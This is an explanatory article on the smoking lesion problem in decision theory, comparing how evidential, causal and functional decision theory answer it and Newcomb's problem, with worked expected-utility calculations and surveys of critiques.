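# Functional decision theory's answer to the smoking lesion problem

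## The smoking lesion problem and the three theories

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In the problem, a lesion makes some people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who would enjoy a cigarette knows all this but does not know whether she has the lesion. The question is whether she should smoke.

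Almost everyone agrees that advice to abstain from smoking would be wrong, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that she would be happiest to learn she had performed. Learning that she smokes would be evidence that she has the lesion, so on the face of it she abstains. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best effects, so she smokes. For decades, philosophers used the problem mainly as an objection to EDT.

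The smoking lesion problem took on a second use when Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a third theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) smokes, like the causal agent, but acts like the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle with the same payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these answers as a sign that FDT differs from both older theories and does better than either. The smoking answer is the less secure of the two. Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent smokes as well, and the answer depends on details that the usual description of the problem leaves open.

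### The figures

Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the story. Of the people with the lesion, which they place in an artery, 99% develop an invariably fatal lung cancer; of the people without it, 1% do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, whether or not she dies soon afterwards, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (The dollars are units of utility, a measure of how much she values an outcome.) She can neither observe the lesion nor do anything about it. That leaves four possible outcomes:

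| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Refrain | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In each column, the agent gets $1,000 more by smoking than by not smoking. The columns differ by $1,000,000, but her choice can't change which column she is in.

Newcomb's problem has the same table with different labels. An agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left, having put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Taking both boxes corresponds to smoking, taking one box to refraining, and a full box B to escaping cancer. People disagree about what the agent should do in this problem. Those who take one box mostly leave with a million and those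 who take both mostly leave with a thousand, but the contents of box B are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way.

### How the evidential and the causal agent reach their answers

All three theories share a rule, which is to maximise expected utility. For each act, multiply the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if one performs the act, and add up the products. A bet with an even chance of 100 units or nothing has an expected utility of 50, to take an example from Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. In symbols:

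EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of an outcome. The theories differ on the meaning of "if a".

On EDT, P(o, if a) is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a). The agent supposes that she has learnt that she does a, updates all her beliefs on that fact as she would on any other evidence, and looks at how likely o has become. To work the sum for the smoking lesion she needs a figure that the story leaves out, namely how well smoking reveals the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take the simplest case in their model of the EDT agent, where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then:

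EU(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

EU(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

So she refrains, by a wide margin. The same two sums serve for Newcomb's problem, with $11,000 for taking both boxes and $990,000 for taking one. (For the EDT agent's one-boxing Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000. This is a slip: their own table of probabilities yields $990,000, and they print that figure themselves when the FDT agent does the identical sum.)

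The assumption that smoking reveals the lesion for certain matters less than one might expect. Let s be the probability that the agent has the lesion given that she smokes, and r the probability that she has it given that she refrains. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.99 − 0.98s in the first case and 0.99 − 0.98r in the second, so refraining beats smoking by

$980,000 × (s − r) − $1,000.

That is positive once s exceeds r by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. A defender of EDT who wants the agent to smoke therefore has to show that her act gives almost no evidence about whether she has the lesion. The tickle defence is an attempt to show this, on the grounds that she has already learnt all she can about the lesion by noticing her desire to smoke.

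CDT replaces conditioning with intervention. There is more than one way to make this precise, and Yudkowsky and Soares borrow theirs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a causal situation as a graph: a node for each variable, and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The smoking lesion needs three nodes, with two arrows between them:

Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

Suppose that half the population has the lesion and that exactly this half smokes. Before we learn anything about a stranger, we should put her chance of cancer at 50%. If we then see her light a cigarette, we can infer that she has the lesion, which causes cancer, so her chance of cancer goes up to 99%. This is called conditioning, and an EDT agent reasons the same way about her own act.

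Pearl's do operator instead computes do(smoke) by setting the smoking node to "smoke", cutting the arrow that runs into it, and recalculating only what lies downstream, meaning the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. Nothing lies downstream of smoking in this graph, so the probabilities of the lesion and of cancer both stay at 50%. This is the right answer for someone who picks a stranger at random and puts a lit cigarette in her mouth, because making her smoke gives no evidence about her arteries. If smoking did cause cancer, as it does outside the thought experiment, the graph would have a third arrow, from smoking to cancer, and do(smoke) would raise the risk.

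On CDT, then, P(o, if a) is P(o | do(a)). Let p be whatever probability the agent gives to her having the lesion. The intervention leaves p alone, and the sums are:

EU(smoke) = $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98p) + $1,000

EU(refrain) = $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98p)

Smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking at every value of p. The CDT agent does not need to estimate how likely she is to have the lesion, because the term containing that probability cancels out. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if p is the probability that box B is empty and is held fixed, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

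### Where the problem came from

The idea that a gene might explain the link between smoking and cancer came from outside philosophy. Topper connects the example with the tobacco companies, which used to claim that the statistical link might be only a correlation. In decision theory, the discussion begins with Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learnt of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969.

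Nozick also gave a medical example. A man who may have inherited a terrible disease is choosing whether to become an academic or an athlete. He would rather be an academic, but the gene for the disease also inclines people towards academic life. Nozick thought it would be absurd for him to choose sport to get better news about his genes. In a note, however, he admitted that the example was not fully satisfactory, because if the man already prefers academic life, that preference should be as strong a sign of the gene as the choice itself. The worry applies equally to smokers who know they want to smoke, and the tickle defence developed from it.

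Smoking appears a few years later, in a letter from Robert Stalnaker to his fellow philosopher David Lewis in May 1972. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980) changes the expected-utility formula by replacing the probability of state S given act A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case". An act can be evidence for a good state of the world without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. He concluded that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

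His smoker's situation is more realistic than that of the smoker in the later problem. The man thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke, and he cannot find out whether he has that temperament. Abstaining would protect him only if the first hypothesis is true. An agent who goes by conditional probabilities counts the whole correlation against smoking, while one who follows Stalnaker's rule counts about half of it. With real cigarettes, half would presumably be enough, so both would abstain. The smoking lesion problem stipulates that the first hypothesis is false, which removes any causal reason to abstain.

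CDT became a recognised rival to EDT with Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Gibbard and Harper hold that it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if one performed it. In their best-known example, King Solomon wants another man's wife. He has read that kings who commit such unjust acts tend to lose their thrones, but only because they lack charisma, which no act of his can change. The unjust act itself does not provoke the revolt. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper also argued that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking, because Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem have the same structure. The version with a lesion, which gave the smoking problem its name, goes back to Brian Skyrms in 1980.

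### Chewing gum and kittens

Some writers think that cigarettes were a poor choice. A reader has to hold in mind that smoking is harmless, which she knows to be false, and an intuition that the agent should abstain may be nothing more than the real world leaking in. In 2010 Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the forerunner of the work on FDT, told the story with chewing gum instead. A gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. The death rates are these:

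| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Within each column, people who chew die less often, because gum protects them a little. But the gene does far more harm than gum does good, so if most chewers carry the gene and most abstainers do not, chewers as a group will die much more often. Suppose that 95% of chewers carry it and 5% of abstainers do. Then about 85% of chewers die, against about 15% of abstainers, and someone who saw only those totals would give up gum and slightly raise her own risk. Abstaining hurts the agent more in this version than in the smoking lesion, because she gives up a medicine rather than a pleasure.

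Another replacement, in the LessWrong article *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, uses a real parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*. It makes infected rats less averse to the smell of cats, so cats eat more of them and the parasite gets back into a cat. Researchers once thought that infection might also make humans fonder of cats. That finding may not have survived replication, but the article assumes that it did. In an imagined experiment, 20% of the subjects who choose to pet a kitten are infected, compared with 10% of those who decline. Petting the kitten gives 1,000 units of pleasure, and being infected takes away 10,000,000.

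In the evidential calculation, the probability of infection is 10 points higher if the agent pets the kitten, which counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, so an agent who follows this calculation leaves the kitten alone. But petting a kitten for five minutes infects nobody, and most readers find that easier to believe than that tobacco is harmless. The example also needs only a weak correlation. Most people who pet the kitten are healthy, which is closer to what a medical study might find than a lesion that nearly always kills.

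### Functional decision theory

FDT, the newest of the three theories, keeps Pearl's operator but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function instead of to her act. Yudkowsky and Soares use "decision function" for the mathematical function that they take an agent's reasoning to compute, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. A CDT agent asks what would happen if her body did a, whereas an FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function returned a, and lets everything that depends on that output change with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It covers ordinary causal effects but can also hold where the act has no causal influence.

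In the formula, P(o, if a) becomes P(o | do(F = a)), where F is a node for the output of the agent's decision function. Set side by side, the three readings are:

| Theory | P(o, if a) | What the agent supposes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | P(o \| a) | She learns that she does a |
| CDT | P(o \| do(a)) | An intervention makes her do a |
| FDT | P(o \| do(F = a)) | Her decision function returns a |

The graph for an FDT agent therefore needs a node that the causal graph lacks, F, with arrows to her act and to anything else that depends on the function's output. When only her act depends directly on F, the FDT agent and the CDT agent calculate the same expected utilities. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in Newcomb's problem the predictor's forecast also depends on F, and that the FDT agent takes one box. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

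## Why functional decision theory treats a lesion unlike a predictor

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem and then smoking looks inconsistent, because the two problems seem to be one problem with different labels. Gibbard and Harper said as much in 1978, though Yudkowsky notes that they said it only in passing. Written out in full, their parity argument has five premises:

1. When the agent chooses, something is already in place that determines whether she gets the million: the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and the lesion, with some luck either way, in the smoking lesion.
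2. Her act has no effect on it.
3. One of her two acts brings her an extra $1,000 whatever else happens.
4. That same act is a sign that she will not get the million.
5. The two problems do not differ in any other way that matters to her choice.

Under these premises, the agent should reason the same way in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, but the premises don't settle which choice she should make. If she gives more weight to the fact that she cannot affect the million and can have the extra $1,000, she takes both boxes and smokes. If she gives more weight to her act as evidence of a bad outcome, she takes one box and doesn't smoke.

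Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the smoking lesion closely resembles Newcomb's problem. They turn the EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem into her model of the smoking lesion just by renaming its parts. The same renaming works for the CDT agent's graph, so neither of the older theories distinguishes the two problems.

Causal theorists use the parity argument against people who take one box. They say that refraining from a harmless cigarette is clearly irrational, so taking one box must be irrational too, and one-boxers end up rich because the predictor happens to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a fair criticism of the EDT agent. They imagine someone who always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. She would do well if a predictor paid people for following that rule, but nobody would adopt it for that reason, because it leads to bad choices almost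 everywhere else. EDT's advice not to smoke is similar evidence against EDT. The smoking answer matters so much to Yudkowsky and Soares because an agent who smokes and takes one box avoids this criticism, so the causal theorist has to show directly that taking one box is irrational.

One-boxers still have to say how the two problems differ, a challenge Nozick put to them in 1969 in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length. Nozick was a two-boxer, but he warned other two-boxers not to rely too much on the analogy. If nobody can find a difference, anyone who argues from the clear case to the unclear one still has to explain why only one of them is clear.

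### Calculators that agree and calculators that match

FDT's answer to Nozick is that a prediction, unlike a lesion, depends on the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this dependence with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but they agree because they compute the same sum.

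Now suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match, but neither depends on the other or on anything they share.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the results agree "for logical rather than causal reasons". Sometimes the link is causal as well. A scribe who copies down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. But the systems don't need a shared causal history. If humans and aliens on different sides of the universe had each discovered arithmetic, their calculators would agree too.

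The simplest application to choice is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically but sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that she cannot influence her twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent asks how their shared reasoning should end. She cooperates because she prefers the outcome in which both cooperate to the one in which both defect.

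The predictor in Newcomb's problem plays the same role as the twin. She need not think the way the agent does, but she has an accurate model of the agent's thinking, perhaps a simulation or a page of notes, and bases her forecast on what the model does. The FDT agent therefore compares only two scenarios: one in which the agent's decision function returns "one box" and box B is 99% likely to be full, and one in which it returns "both" and box B is 99% likely to be empty.

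A lesion contains no such model. It is a patch of damaged artery, and it would cause cancer in someone who had never been offered a cigarette. At no stage of the disease does anything work out what the patient's decision function would return. The pink calculators are not a perfect parallel, because their colours match by coincidence, whereas smoking and cancer go together because the lesion causes both. A closer one would be two calculators from a factory that paints everything pink. The colours would then have a common cause, but repainting the calculator in Paris would still do nothing to the one in Tokyo. So the FDT agent compares smoking with some probability p of cancer and refraining with the same p, and she smokes. (The full calculation is less tidy, because the lesion also affects what she wants.)

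Yudkowsky and Soares therefore reject the fifth premise, that the problems differ in no other way that matters. They accept the second premise. An FDT agent who takes one box does not believe she is sending a signal into the past. She objects to how the causal theorist compares the two acts, by varying what her body does while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

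This reply requires FDT to reason about what would follow if a decision function returned a different output. But if the function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Supposing that it returned "both" means supposing something impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They also have no general method for determining what depends on a given function, so someone has to give the FDT agent that information. Most people would readily agree that a predictor's simulation depends on the agent's reasoning and that an artery does not. A predictor who used only statistics about people like the agent would be harder to classify.

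### What happens if everyone chooses differently

One can test the alleged difference without settling what subjunctive dependence is. Take a large population, half of it with the lesion, and suppose that every decision function in it returns "refrain". The cancer rate is 50%, just as it was when only the people with the lesion smoked. Now suppose that they all return "smoke". The cancer rate is still 50%, and everyone is $1,000 better off. Do the same with a population facing Newcomb's predictor, and the number of millionaires changes enormously:

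| Share who get the million | Everyone declines the extra $1,000 | Everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 99% | 1% |
| Smoking lesion | 50% | 50% |

Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge a decision theory by how much its followers gain on average, and by that standard the best agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

A causal theorist can accept every figure in this table but reply that no agent chooses for a whole population, and that her own box is already full or empty when she chooses. Someone who thinks the two problems should get the same answer can object that the test removes the correlation in the smoking lesion problem. If everyone refrains, refraining is no longer a sign of good health, so premise 4 is no longer true of that population.

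### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky also argues for the difference from what a CDT agent herself would want. Suppose that before the predictor makes her prediction, the agent can irrevocably resolve to take only box B. (Yudkowsky imagines that humans have evolved the ability to make such resolutions to stick to diets.) The resolution causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the CDT agent expects $990,000 if she makes it. If she doesn't, the predictor will foresee that she takes both boxes, and she can expect only $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the chance to make the resolution.

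If the CDT agent were offered the chance to make a binding promise not to smoke, she would turn it down, because she would give up a pleasure worth $1,000 to her without changing her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky first made this point with his chewing-gum version, where the promise would be even worse for her. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument with cigarettes and cite Burgess (2004) for the CDT agent's two reactions. They conclude that the problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions, since even an agent who answers them alike would prepare for them differently.

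The difference might be due to timing. The resolution to take one box comes before the prediction, whereas the promise not to smoke, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, comes before the cancer spreads but after the lesion is present. A fair comparison requires a promise that takes effect before the hidden cause does. Yudkowsky describes a case that allows such a promise, although he uses it mainly against EDT.

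In Newcomb's Soda, a subject in a double-blind trial is about to drink one of two sodas. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who gets the chocolate soda receives a million dollars after the trial. Everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. A pseudo-random program gives each soda to half the subjects, and 90% of earlier subjects ate the flavour that matched their soda. Eating vanilla corresponds to smoking, and having drunk the vanilla soda corresponds to having the lesion.

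If the subject can bind herself before she drinks anything, a CDT agent still sees no reason to promise to eat chocolate. The program will hand out the sodas as it would have done anyway. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the timing is everything:

| When the promise takes effect | Promise to take one box? | Promise to eat chocolate? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, or before the soda | Yes | No |
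| After the prediction, or after the soda | No | No |

An EDT agent would make the same two promises or refusals in the upper row. Before she drinks the soda, her promise is no evidence about which soda she will get, so she expects $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate. After she drinks it, she expects $101,000 from vanilla and $900,000 from chocolate, so she changes her mind. The two older theories agree about early promises, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the problems have different structures.

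He seems to be right on that narrow point. Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent is disposed to do, whereas the lesion and the soda do not. But in the standard versions the agent chooses after the prediction, in the lower row, and there the CDT agent sees no difference between the predictor and the lesion or soda. As Yudkowsky himself explains on her behalf, an early promise makes her take one box and also makes the predictor fill it, while a later decision has only the first effect. She wants the same thing at both times, but by the later one she can no longer influence the predictor.

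Yudkowsky answers that the agent who promises and the agent who decides on the spot get the same payoff, since the predictor foresees both equally well. He concedes that this "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement". The causal theorist will say that the early promise caused the agent to get the million, while the late decision was merely correlated with getting it.

To get from promises to choices, FDT needs the further principle that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Yudkowsky and Soares state this principle when they discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. They add that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would rather stop following CDT. Burgess accepts that consequence, as did the philosopher James Joyce in a conversation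 with Yudkowsky and Soares. Both hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later prefer another.

This is easier to accept if one thinks, as Schwarz does in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, that an agent who has bound herself no longer decides anything, because she has turned her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. On this view, a rational agent may well end up taking one box, but she cannot rationally decide to take it.

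Schwarz also doubts that one-boxers do better in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but someone disposed to take one box in the original problem gets $1,000, while someone disposed to take both gets $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem fair if it rewards people for their predicted acts rather than for how they reach decisions. They could object that the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem from the one she has set. Schwarz sees no reason to treat his case as less fair than the original. Either way, Newcomb's Revenge does not restore the parity between predictor and lesion, because the demon also responds to how the agent is disposed to choose.

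### The case for matching answers

Those who think that the two problems deserve the same answer disagree about what it is. Causal theorists smoke and take both boxes. They can accept that the prediction tracks the agent's reasoning in a way that cancer does not, but they deny that this matters once the boxes are full or empty. They also don't see one-boxers' greater wealth as an objection to their view. Schwarz grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that one-boxers end up richer, but still holds that taking both boxes is rational.

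*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a LessWrong essay, defends the opposite pair of answers, recommending one box in Newcomb's problem and chocolate in Newcomb's Soda. People who want to separate Newcomb's problem from the medical cases often say that you cannot change your genes. The essay replies that you cannot change what is in box B either, yet one-boxers still take one box.

Its main example is the A,B-Game. Carriers of one gene live to 100, while carriers of another die of cancer at 40 on average. You must press button A or button B, and Omega, a predictor who is never wrong, tells you that everyone who presses A has the good gene and everyone who presses B has the bad one. According to the essay, most people would press A and would pay a lot to do so. If pressing A amounts to choosing your genes, that is no stranger than choosing what is in box B in Newcomb's problem.

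The example is a hard case for FDT. Omega reports the match between buttons and genes but does not assign the genes, and nothing in the description makes them depend on a model of the player's reasoning. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard the gene seems to be like a lesion, so an FDT agent should refuse to pay even a dollar to press A. She then presses B, knowing that everyone who does so has the bad gene. If she criticises two-boxers because they predictably end up poor, she needs to explain why it does not matter that B-pressers predictably die young. She can answer that her choice does not affect who was born with which gene. But two-boxers likewise say that their choice does not affect what is in the boxes, so she has to appeal to the predictor's model to explain why the excuse works only for her.

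The essay is less convincing about promises. It argues that if all the earlier subjects in Newcomb's Soda had also bound themselves, and their promises still matched their sodas, an evidential agent should promise to eat chocolate. That is correct, but a random program has no way to produce such a match. If promises made beforehand kept matching the sodas, we would naturally conclude that somebody was predicting the promises, which would make this a case of Newcomb's problem.

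Yudkowsky tried both problems, each with an accuracy of 90%, on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, although one of them first said chocolate and another felt that his two answers were inconsistent. Four friends of the theory's inventor are a weak sample, but their answers are some evidence against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential considerations together. The stakes and the odds are the same in both problems, so any fixed weighting would give matching answers.

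Other critics on LessWrong doubt that Yudkowsky's approach leads to smoking at all. They point out that the predictor works from the state of the agent's brain, so supposing that she chooses differently means supposing that her brain was in a different state beforehand, and therefore that the contents of the box differ. But if the lesion goes with smoking no matter how people reach their decision, then supposing a different choice should also mean supposing that her artery was different. They argue that anyone who takes one box because of this kind of reasoning should also refrain from smoking.

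An FDT agent can reply that she keeps her brain and its history fixed, lesion included, and supposes only that the function her brain computes has a different output. The predictor's model computes the same function, so the forecast changes too, while the artery stays the same. But that supposition is a counterpossible, and unless FDT can explain how to reason from counterpossibles, critics can fairly ask why the forecast should change while everything else correlated with the choice stays the same.

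## The calculation that tells the agent to smoke

The evidential and causal agents can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for the smoking lesion, but the FDT agent cannot. If she only relabelled the prediction in her Newcomb graph as "cancer", an arrow would run from the output of her decision function to the disease, and she would refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw a new graph for her.

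Deleting the arrow from her decision function to cancer is not enough. The lesion would then lead only to cancer and the function only to the act, so the lesion would no longer make anyone smoke. An arrow from the lesion to the function's output would reconnect them, but Levinstein and Soares explain, in discussing a similar case, why we can't draw one. The function's output for a given set of beliefs and goals is a mathematical fact, which a lesion can't change.

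A commenter on the LessWrong post *Counterfactuals smoking lesion vs Newcomb's* makes a broader objection. They think it is nonsense to ask what a decision theory with an exact mathematical definition would do if it had the lesion, because a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke is a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having the lesion affect what the agent wants.

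### Two utility functions, two decision functions

In their formal version of the problem, smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it, who mildly dislike smoking. The two groups' utility functions are otherwise the same. The −$1 is arbitrary, since any negative figure would make people without the lesion prefer not to smoke.

An agent's decision function takes her utility function and beliefs as input. Two people who both follow FDT but want different things are therefore computing different functions, here called F(like) and F(dislike). The agent runs F(like) if she has the lesion and F(dislike) if she doesn't, but she cannot tell which. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a black box to her and concede that such ignorance of one's own desires is unrealistic. As before, p is the probability she gives to having the lesion, strictly between 0 and 1.

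The agent can calculate with preferences she cannot see. F(like) uses the figure of $1,000 the way a calculator uses a stored number without displaying it, so she can compare the results without learning which figure went into them. She also works out what would follow if F(like) returned something else, without knowing that F(like) is the function she is running.

This calculation is also circular, because the input to F(like) includes a model of the world in which one variable stands for the output of F(like). Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless. The agent can work out what would follow from each possible value of the variable without knowing the actual one, and a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

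### The arrows in the graph

Three arrows lead to the act, one from the lesion and one from the output of each function. The lesion works as a switch:

- If the agent has the lesion, her act is whatever F(like) returns.
- If she does not have it, her act is whatever F(dislike) returns.

Another arrow runs from the lesion to cancer. A node for luck also has an arrow to cancer, because the lesion does not fully determine who gets the disease. The labels on this node are left over from Newcomb's problem and don't quite fit, since people without the lesion get cancer when they are "lucky". The act and whether the agent survives make up the outcome, which has a utility.

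No arrow runs from either function to the lesion or to cancer. The arrows from F(like) lead only to the act, and then to the outcome and its utility. So when the agent applies the do operator to F(like), the probability of the lesion stays at p whether she sets the output to "smoke" or to "refrain".

This supposition leaves the influence of the lesion on smoking in place, whereas the causal agent's do(smoke) cuts the arrow from the lesion to her act. *Counterfactuals smoking lesion vs Newcomb's* describes that cut in physical terms, with the lesion affecting the brain by sending it hormones and one imagining that the hormones never arrive. By the post's own account, this contradicts the description of the problem. On the FDT agent's supposition, the lesion still selects F(like), and F(like) still controls the act but returns a different answer. No arrow runs into F(like), so there is nothing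 to cut, but the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible.

### The two sums

Take an agent who does have the lesion, and who is therefore running F(like) without knowing it. She has two cases to consider.

In the first, which has probability p, she has the lesion. Her 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 to her, and F(like) determines what she does. If it returns "smoke", she gains another $1,000.

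In the second, which has probability 1 − p, she does not have the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 99%, which is worth $990,000, and F(dislike) controls what she does. Let q be the probability that F(dislike) returns "smoke". She adds q × $1,000 for this possibility. (That is a strange price for a cigarette she would dislike, but F(like) values every cigarette at $1,000.)

Putting the cases together gives:

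EU(F(like) = smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

EU(F(like) = refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The (1 − p) term is the same in both sums, so subtracting the second line from the first cancels it, and q disappears with it. The difference is p × $1,000, which is positive for every p above zero, so the agent smokes. The intervention overwrites any prior belief she had about what F(like) would return.

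Suppose, for example, that half the population has the lesion and that F(dislike) certainly returns "refrain". Then p is 0.5, q is 0, and the sums are:

EU(F(like) = smoke) = 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500

EU(F(like) = refrain) = 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,000

The causal agent also smokes, but she calculates that smoking is worth the full $1,000 more than refraining. She supposes that her body smokes, and under that supposition it smokes whether or not she has the lesion. The FDT agent supposes only that F(like) returns "smoke". If she does not have the lesion, F(dislike) determines her act, whatever F(like) returns. Levinstein and Soares calculate the same way in the case mentioned above, where a lesion affects who can bring themselves to shoot a tyrant. Situations in which FDT's advice doesn't affect the act do not count for or against that advice.

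The gain shrinks as p shrinks. If only one person in a hundred has the lesion, the gain is $10. If the agent learned for certain that she had the lesion, the gain would rise to $1,000, since she would expect $11,000 from smoking and $10,000 from refraining. Learning this would be terrible news, but it would give her no reason to refrain.

### The agent who dislikes smoking

Yudkowsky and Soares state that the correct value of q is 0 and leave the proof to the reader. It takes the same steps, this time for an agent without the lesion, who is running F(dislike) and values every cigarette at −$1. Let t be the probability she gives to F(like) returning "smoke". Then:

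EU(F(dislike) = smoke) = p × ($10,000 − t × $1) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 − $1)

EU(F(dislike) = refrain) = p × ($10,000 − t × $1) + (1 − p) × $990,000

Refraining is better by (1 − p) × $1, which is 50 cents if p is 0.5. The margin is tiny, but it is positive for every p below 1, so she refrains.

The statement that FDT recommends smoking is therefore shorthand. FDT recommends smoking to agents who like it, who in this model are exactly the agents with the lesion. It recommends that everyone else refrain, because they do not enjoy cigarettes.

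In a population of only FDT agents, half of them with the lesion, those with the lesion will smoke and the rest will not. Then 99% of the smokers and 1% of the others get cancer, the same correlation that Yudkowsky and Soares build into their model of the EDT agent. But if F(like) had returned "refrain", the same people would have got cancer, and the population would have lost an average of $500 per agent. Each agent with the lesion calculates the same $500 gain for herself.

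### If the two functions move together

The calculation uses the same q whichever output of F(like) the agent imagines. This may be unjustified, because F(like) and F(dislike) apply the same rule to inputs that differ only in the value of a cigarette. Levinstein and Soares say that the outputs of sufficiently similar algorithms should vary together in an agent's suppositions, but they admit that nobody has a full theory of how similar the algorithms must be. A commenter on *Counterfactuals smoking lesion vs Newcomb's* goes further, arguing that an FDT agent should regard herself as deciding together with all other FDT agents, so they should all do the same thing, with or without the lesion.

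Suppose, then, that F(like) and F(dislike) must return the same output. The agent's act no longer depends on which of them is in control:

EU(both = smoke) = p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $991,000

EU(both = refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

The gain from smoking is now $1,000 for every value of p, as it is for the causal agent. The link might also be partial. Let k be the amount by which q rises when the agent switches F(like) from "refrain" to "smoke" in imagination. The gain is then

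$1,000 × (p + (1 − p) × k).

With k at 0 this is the original result, and with k at 1 it is the full $1,000. Linking the functions more closely thus strengthens the case for smoking. (A negative k could reverse it, but it is hard to see why F(dislike) should become more likely to return "smoke" if F(like) returned "refrain".) The figures for p = 0.5 are:

| What the agent supposes | Smoke | Refrain | Gain from smoking |
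|---|---|---|---|
| F(like) changes, F(dislike) returns "refrain" | $500,500 | $500,000 | $500 |
| F(like) changes, F(dislike) returns "smoke" | $501,000 | $500,500 | $500 |
| Both functions change together | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Her act changes (CDT) | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |

The assumption of equal outputs works as a check on the verdict, but it cannot be true in this model. Even if both agents assumed it, the one who likes smoking would conclude that both functions should return "smoke" and the one who dislikes it would conclude that both should return "refrain", so their outputs would differ.

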